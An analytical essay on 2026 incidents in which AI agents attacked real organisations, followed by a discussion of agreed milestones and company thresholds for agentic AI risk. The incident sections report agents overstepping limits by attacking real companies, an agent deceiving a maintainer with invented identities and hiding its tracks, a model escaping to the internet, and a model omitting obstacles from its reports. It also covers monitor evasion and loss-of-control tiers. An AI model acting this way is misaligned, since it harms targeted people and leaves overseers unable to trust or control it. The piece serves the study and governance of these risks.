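The unreleased model's behaviour is the clearest evidence for the innocent explanation, because it acted on a false belief and stopped after correcting it. Anthropic says it saw no evidence in any of the runs of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and that models which continued after recognising a real system assumed the system was part of the challenge. But its account gives that reason for only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. In the other two, the model knew the company was real and carried on. Anthropic doesn't explain why, and a false belief wouldn't account for it, though zeal would.

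In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it thought it was being tested, whereas here Mythos 5 behaved worse because it thought so. A model that suspects a test can become more careful if the test seems to be about its morals, but more reckless if it seems to be about its hacking. Developers therefore can't assume a model that treats everything as a test will behave well.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, and Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models respond better. It rightly adds that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different targets and clues, and the newest also attacked a real company before it stopped.

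### Fake identities and a real maintainer

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what the agents could do with the resources of a human attacker.

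Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The real difference is probably smaller, because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

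The agent in the AISI case deceived people, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack had mostly tried to deceive a scorer. That makes the AISI case more worrying, and a little closer to what we would expect from an agent with a persistent goal. However, the deception served the challenge AISI had set, and AISI concludes that it was a by-product of the agent's persistence.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had convinced the agent that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, creating the same pressure as the broken ExploitGym tasks. But AISI also saw this behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. The agent also had no instruction to leave people on the internet alone, because AISI had assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need one.

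It is hard to tell whether the agent was overeager to complete the task or chasing a score, because finding the protected data was both the task and the measure of success, and the agent wasn't faking a result. AISI also couldn't establish when the agent knew that the people it was writing to were real. If it thought they were characters in an exercise, it was playing a role under poor supervision, but if it knew they were real, it was willing to manipulate strangers for the sake of a test.

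In one of AISI's incidents, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. This bears on the Hugging Face case because most of AISI's incidents involved an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's methods of training agents to cooperate can't be the only source of such behaviour.

The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' products, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did, METR examined the transcripts, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

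### When a habit becomes a goal

The 2026 cases can all be explained without a persistent goal. Score-chasing fits the Hugging Face attack best, and eagerness to complete the task, often combined with a mistaken belief, fits most of what Anthropic and AISI found. None of these accounts describes agents copying themselves across the internet or sabotaging their retraining, which is evidence against the expectation that agents would start doing so.

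But a trained habit is not sharply distinct from a goal, because both can carry over from one situation to another. OpenAI found that agents tried to succeed by forbidden means in spreadsheet, software and website tasks and in hacking tests, though nobody had asked them to. This resembles the desire for reward that Christiano thought likely in 2023.

The habit would look much more like a goal if it continued in work where nothing resembled a score, or if agents tried to protect it, for example by hiding it from the people trying to train it out of them. The accounts of 2026 contain little evidence of either, but they could easily have missed it, because all the attacks happened in tests that had a score. METR's investigation also did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

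The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents beyond the summer's, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated for the "motives" behind them and how those arose in training. A useful investigation would give the same model ordinary work with a broken tool, an easy way to report the problem and nobody scoring the result. If the model reported the fault, that would support the view that scoring had caused its earlier behaviour. If it still broke into another company's systems, that would be much harder to explain as a bad habit from taking tests.

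## How should a milestone be written, judged and tied to action?

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies that nobody had told them to attack, but informed people still disagreed about whether dangerous agentic AI had arrived. After an event like that, both sides can usually explain why it fits what they already thought. That is harder if they agreed beforehand on a milestone, an observable event that should change their beliefs or trigger an action.

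### Waiting for an alarm

If some future event were certain to convince everyone, observers would not need to agree on milestones. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that no such event will come before artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference.

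Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks AI will only ever produce evidence, like the smoke, and never a shared signal like the alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. After any achievement, someone can say that the task was easier than it had seemed.

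Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. One suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other a score of 80–90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence didn't come from any worked-out model of progress. His question is also a good way to get a milestone from a sceptic, because her answer commits her to a claim that events could contradict.

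Grace (2021) agrees that people in groups often react too little, but doubts that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was ringing. She thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence accumulates, they discuss it, and a few individuals risk embarrassment early. Her example is ozone depletion, which a small group investigated first. An official American report supported them in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

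Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings partly because a university official decided long before that they must, when the official didn't risk looking frightened. Grace recommends something similar for AI, which is to find measurable benchmarks early and get authoritative agreement on what they mean and which precautions should follow.

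Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive against waiting for an unspecified event, but much less so against using a test that particular people have agreed on. He predicted that whenever someone proposed an alarm, someone else would soon contradict them with a different proposal. That may be true, but two people who disagree need only find a test that both accept.

### Tests that could move either side

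In November 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered to pay for benchmarks of this kind. Ajeya Cotra led the effort, which eventually gave out $25 million. Experts who were sceptical of the danger and experts who were worried about it had made the same forecasts about existing benchmarks, so higher scores were unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

In its call, Open Philanthropy asked above all for three properties. One was construct validity, which is how closely a test measures what it is meant to measure, here how much impact agents will soon have on the world. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions to games because it expected enthusiasts and sceptics to draw very different conclusions from the same game score.

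A benchmark should also include some tasks so hard and so useful that success would clearly matter. Mustafa Suleyman, for example, proposed telling an AI system to make a million dollars. Finally, the benchmark should have a continuous scale, so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. Scores on several benchmarks have jumped quickly from below 10% to above 50%, which gives people little warning. Designers can reduce such jumps by giving partial credit or by including tasks that range widely in difficulty.

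Open Philanthropy wanted high scores to make sceptics take the danger more seriously and low scores to make worried experts less worried, at least for now. Both matter, because a high score is evidence of danger only if a low score would have been evidence against it. A low score is reassuring only if the agents had working tools.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy wanted each benchmark's hardest tasks to take a typical expert at least a few hours. By early 2025, its *Request for Proposals* for better evaluations asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take days or more. In 2026, METR's estimate of the best agents' time horizon passed 12 hours, and people still disagreed about whether agentic AI had arrived. Evidently, people need to set a hard test and also say beforehand what they will believe if an agent passes it.

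### Three drafts

The milestones below are illustrations that nobody has adopted, and their probabilities are invented. There is one for each sense in which agentic AI could arrive, and a sceptic and a worried observer have agreed on the terms of each.

| | Acting through tools | Autonomous competence | Persistent goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed claim | By the end of 2029, people will routinely let agents spend money without approving each payment | By the end of 2029, agents will be able to do most of a remote software engineer's work unaided | Current training methods give AI systems persistent goals of their own |
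| Observation | Banks let a customer's agent make payments of $500 or more that she has not individually approved | One agent attempts 20 new software projects without human help; each took a professional about 40 hours | An agent does five unrelated kinds of ordinary, unscored work, with a broken tool and an easy way to report it; halfway through, the user changes the goal |
| Threshold | At least three of the ten largest US banks | Reviewers accept at least 16 projects; cheating counts as failure | In at least three kinds of work, the agent secretly pursues the same unassigned aim in 5% or more of runs |
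| Judge | A consumer organisation that reads the banks' published terms | Professionals who review the agent's work mixed with human work, without knowing which is which | Two outside teams that work separately and have full access to the model |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| Forecast of success | Sceptic 28%, worried observer 58% | Sceptic 15%, worried observer 40% | Sceptic 3%, worried observer 16% |
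| Change of belief if reached | Sceptic 30% to 75%, worried observer 80% to 97% | Sceptic 10% to 40%, worried observer 60% to 90% | Sceptic 2% to 23%, worried observer 50% to 94% |
| Change of belief otherwise | Sceptic 30% to 13%, worried observer 80% to 57% | With four or fewer accepted: sceptic 10% to 1%, worried observer 60% to 13% | Sceptic 2% to 1%, worried observer 50% to 42% |
| Resulting step | Regulators require spending caps and a record of each agent's payments | Developers must pass an outside test of their isolation before agents run unattended with access to passwords | The developer withdraws the model from unsupervised work until both teams can no longer find the aim |

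Products that act through tools were already on sale in 2025, so the first milestone is about how much people will let agents do without approval, which is still disputed.

The numbers in each column have to be consistent with one another. For the software projects, suppose both observers think an agent has a 60% chance of reaching the threshold if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The sceptic, who gives the claim a 10% probability, should then forecast success with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%. Success would multiply her odds by six, raising her probability for the claim to 40%. Suppose they also agree that the chance of four or fewer accepted projects is 5% if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. That result would divide the odds by ten, lowering the worried observer's probability from 60% to 13%, which is the kind of reassurance Open Philanthropy was hoping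 for. Five to 15 accepted projects would change either observer's probability only slightly.

Reaching the third milestone would raise concern much more than missing it would reduce concern. The teams are assumed to have only a 30% chance of reaching the threshold if systems do have such goals, because a model that recognised the test could hide its aim, and a 2% chance if systems don't. If better methods of reading a model's internal activity raised the 30% to 80%, a negative result would lower the worried observer's estimate from 50% to 17% instead of 42%. Research on detection would therefore make the milestone more useful to sceptics as well.

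After a positive result, the sceptic would give the claim about goals a 23% chance of being true, so she would still think it probably false. She could accept the resulting step without being convinced, as she could with isolating a company's agents.

### A vaguer version

Suppose the two observers had instead agreed that agentic AI will have arrived if "AI can do a week's work on its own by the end of 2027". They would already be arguing over METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The worried observer could cite the time horizon of over 270 hours and the sceptic the one of 11.3 hours, which differ only in how METR counted cheating. The sceptic might add that succeeding half the time isn't good enough, and that Naam estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI at 80% reliability.

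Both would be quoting real figures, because their sentence doesn't specify the kind of work, the success rate or how to treat cheating. The version in the table specifies all three. It also requires new projects, because a developer that wants to pass, or to avoid the resulting step, could otherwise train or prepare its agent for familiar ones.

Companies' own thresholds have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm and Critical for those that create new kinds of these risks. One way for a model to reach Critical in self-improvement is to make a generation of AI progress take a fifth as long as it did in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

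*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of progress or say how many months are "several". It also argues that the threshold comes too late. If "several" means seven, the threshold will be reached only after 35 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The essay favors halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body.

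The criticism is fair, but the replacement has problems too. Two months is about 350 working hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its January 2026 tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but the parties would still have to decide how to count cheating. Depending on that choice, GPT-5.6 Sol was either far below the line or fairly close to it.

### The lines companies have drawn

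OpenAI's framework has firm thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not for autonomy itself. It lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as "research categories" because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand well enough how they could lead to severe harm. If a model is High or Critical in one of the main categories, OpenAI responds to concern about long-range autonomy with a report on safeguards against misalignment. For autonomous replication, it may respond by making it a main category.

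OpenAI goes a little further in a document it wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers for loss of control, which it defines as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model:

- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complex tasks of many steps, but not as well as an expert, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
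- Tier 2: it is broadly equivalent to an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.
- Tier 3: it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control.

OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. The tiers combine competence with stealth, which makes some systems hard to place. An agent that could fool every monitor but wrote mediocre software would be more worrying than tier 1 suggests, yet it wouldn't meet tier 2's description. The tier 3 threshold is also hard to apply, since evaluators would have to recognise a model whose evasion they can't reliably detect.

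The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a similar threshold. A model reaches it when its stealth and situational awareness are strong enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The initial response is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which works only while people or programs can understand that reasoning.

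According to the same critique of OpenAI's red line, Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's is a fivefold increase. The choice of number matters because METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which would put the company close to the first threshold but far from the second. This comparison assumes that the two companies and METR mean the same thing by progress, which nobody has established.

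The EU code makes loss of control one of four risks that companies following it must assess, but lets each company define its own tiers. The legal documents do set a lower threshold for harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

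Nearly all these lines describe what a system can do. That suits claims about autonomous competence, but a model could be capable of evading control without ever trying to. OpenAI does consider a model's propensity to underperform on tests or undermine safeguards, but only in its research categories. A company could therefore stay within every firm threshold above while outside researchers found good evidence that its model had persistent goals. This is one reason to write a separate milestone for persistent goals.

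### When a line was reached

Two companies loosened their promises before they were tested. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

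The case for such exceptions is serious, because a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But the exceptions make the milestone depend partly on what rivals do, so outsiders can't predict the company's response from its model's test results alone.

The first public dispute over a threshold came after the attack on Hugging Face. Several AI safety experts told Fortune in July 2026 that OpenAI's models appeared to have crossed the company's Critical threshold, at which it had promised to pause development. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

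The wording allows both views. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". People can accept every detail of METR's report and still disagree about whether the agents' strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. Yudkowsky was right that such evidence can be ambiguous, as smoke is ambiguous evidence of a fire.

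On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack. It paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

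Acting on "cannot rule out" makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because uncertainty then leads to caution. OpenAI has said it applies the rule more generally. It has also said it treats a single round of testing as showing a model's minimum ability, since better tools or instructions may bring out more.

Later in August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI had paused two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, vice-president Amelia Glaese told reporters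 that affected work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes".

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began a limited release, with full hacking abilities available only to a small group of testers. This did not necessarily break OpenAI's 2025 framework, which required it to halt development only "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could end the halt by writing that standard and meeting it. It had defined the Critical threshold in advance but left the conditions for crossing it unspecified until it had a finished product waiting.

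OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. It had good reason to, because much of the document dated from 2023 and the company had learned a lot since. But if a company replaces a threshold just as a model reaches it, nobody can score the forecasts about the old one. It would be better to publish a verdict under the old wording first, then apply the new wording to later models.

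The next pause came after a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back such models because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, despite that model's known tendency to leave obstacles out of its reports.

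These pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes accept delays for safety, but weaker evidence that milestones cause it to. Astra's rating came from a threshold written in advance, but the September pause came from an accident that any company might have wanted to investigate. OpenAI has since added safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before public release, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A regular review is more useful than an improvised pause if outsiders know the criteria for passing it.

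### Who decides whether it happened

In most current arrangements, the developer decides whether a milestone has been reached. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the result. The developer knows its model best and can test it earliest, but it also has the most to lose from a positive result. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only main category with no outside evaluators in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, and reaching that threshold would halt OpenAI's own research.

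An evaluator embedded in the company can see unreleased models and internal records but isn't responsible for sales. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Such access would have helped METR, which could not question the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators who see the evidence may still be unable to publish it. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's study of the company's research.

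Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that outside evaluators already had too little access and that stricter security would reduce it further. Isolating a model well enough that it can't escape also makes it harder for outsiders to test. If the two observers in the table want two separate teams to judge the third milestone, they should get the developer to agree on access before anyone runs the test.

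An auditor has the narrower job of checking whether the company followed its own rules. An auditor could check a clear threshold, such as 16 projects out of 20, but would struggle to check one as vague as "several months". In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

A government has no model to sell when it judges one, and unlike an evaluator, it can compel a company to act. The UK's AI Security Institute already has the expertise to run difficult tests. But governments have their own interests, including keeping their companies ahead of foreign rivals. Under most current rules, they also check a company's process rather than declare that a model has crossed a line. California's law and the EU code, for example, both let OpenAI write its own tiers.

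The developer could run the agent, outsiders could choose the tasks and announce the result, and a regulator could enforce the step the parties had agreed on. For the software milestone, this division would prevent the developer from choosing easy or familiar projects, and the regulator would not have to judge code. Under the voluntary commitments of 2026, by contrast, a company that disagreed with its embedded evaluator could still go ahead with a release.
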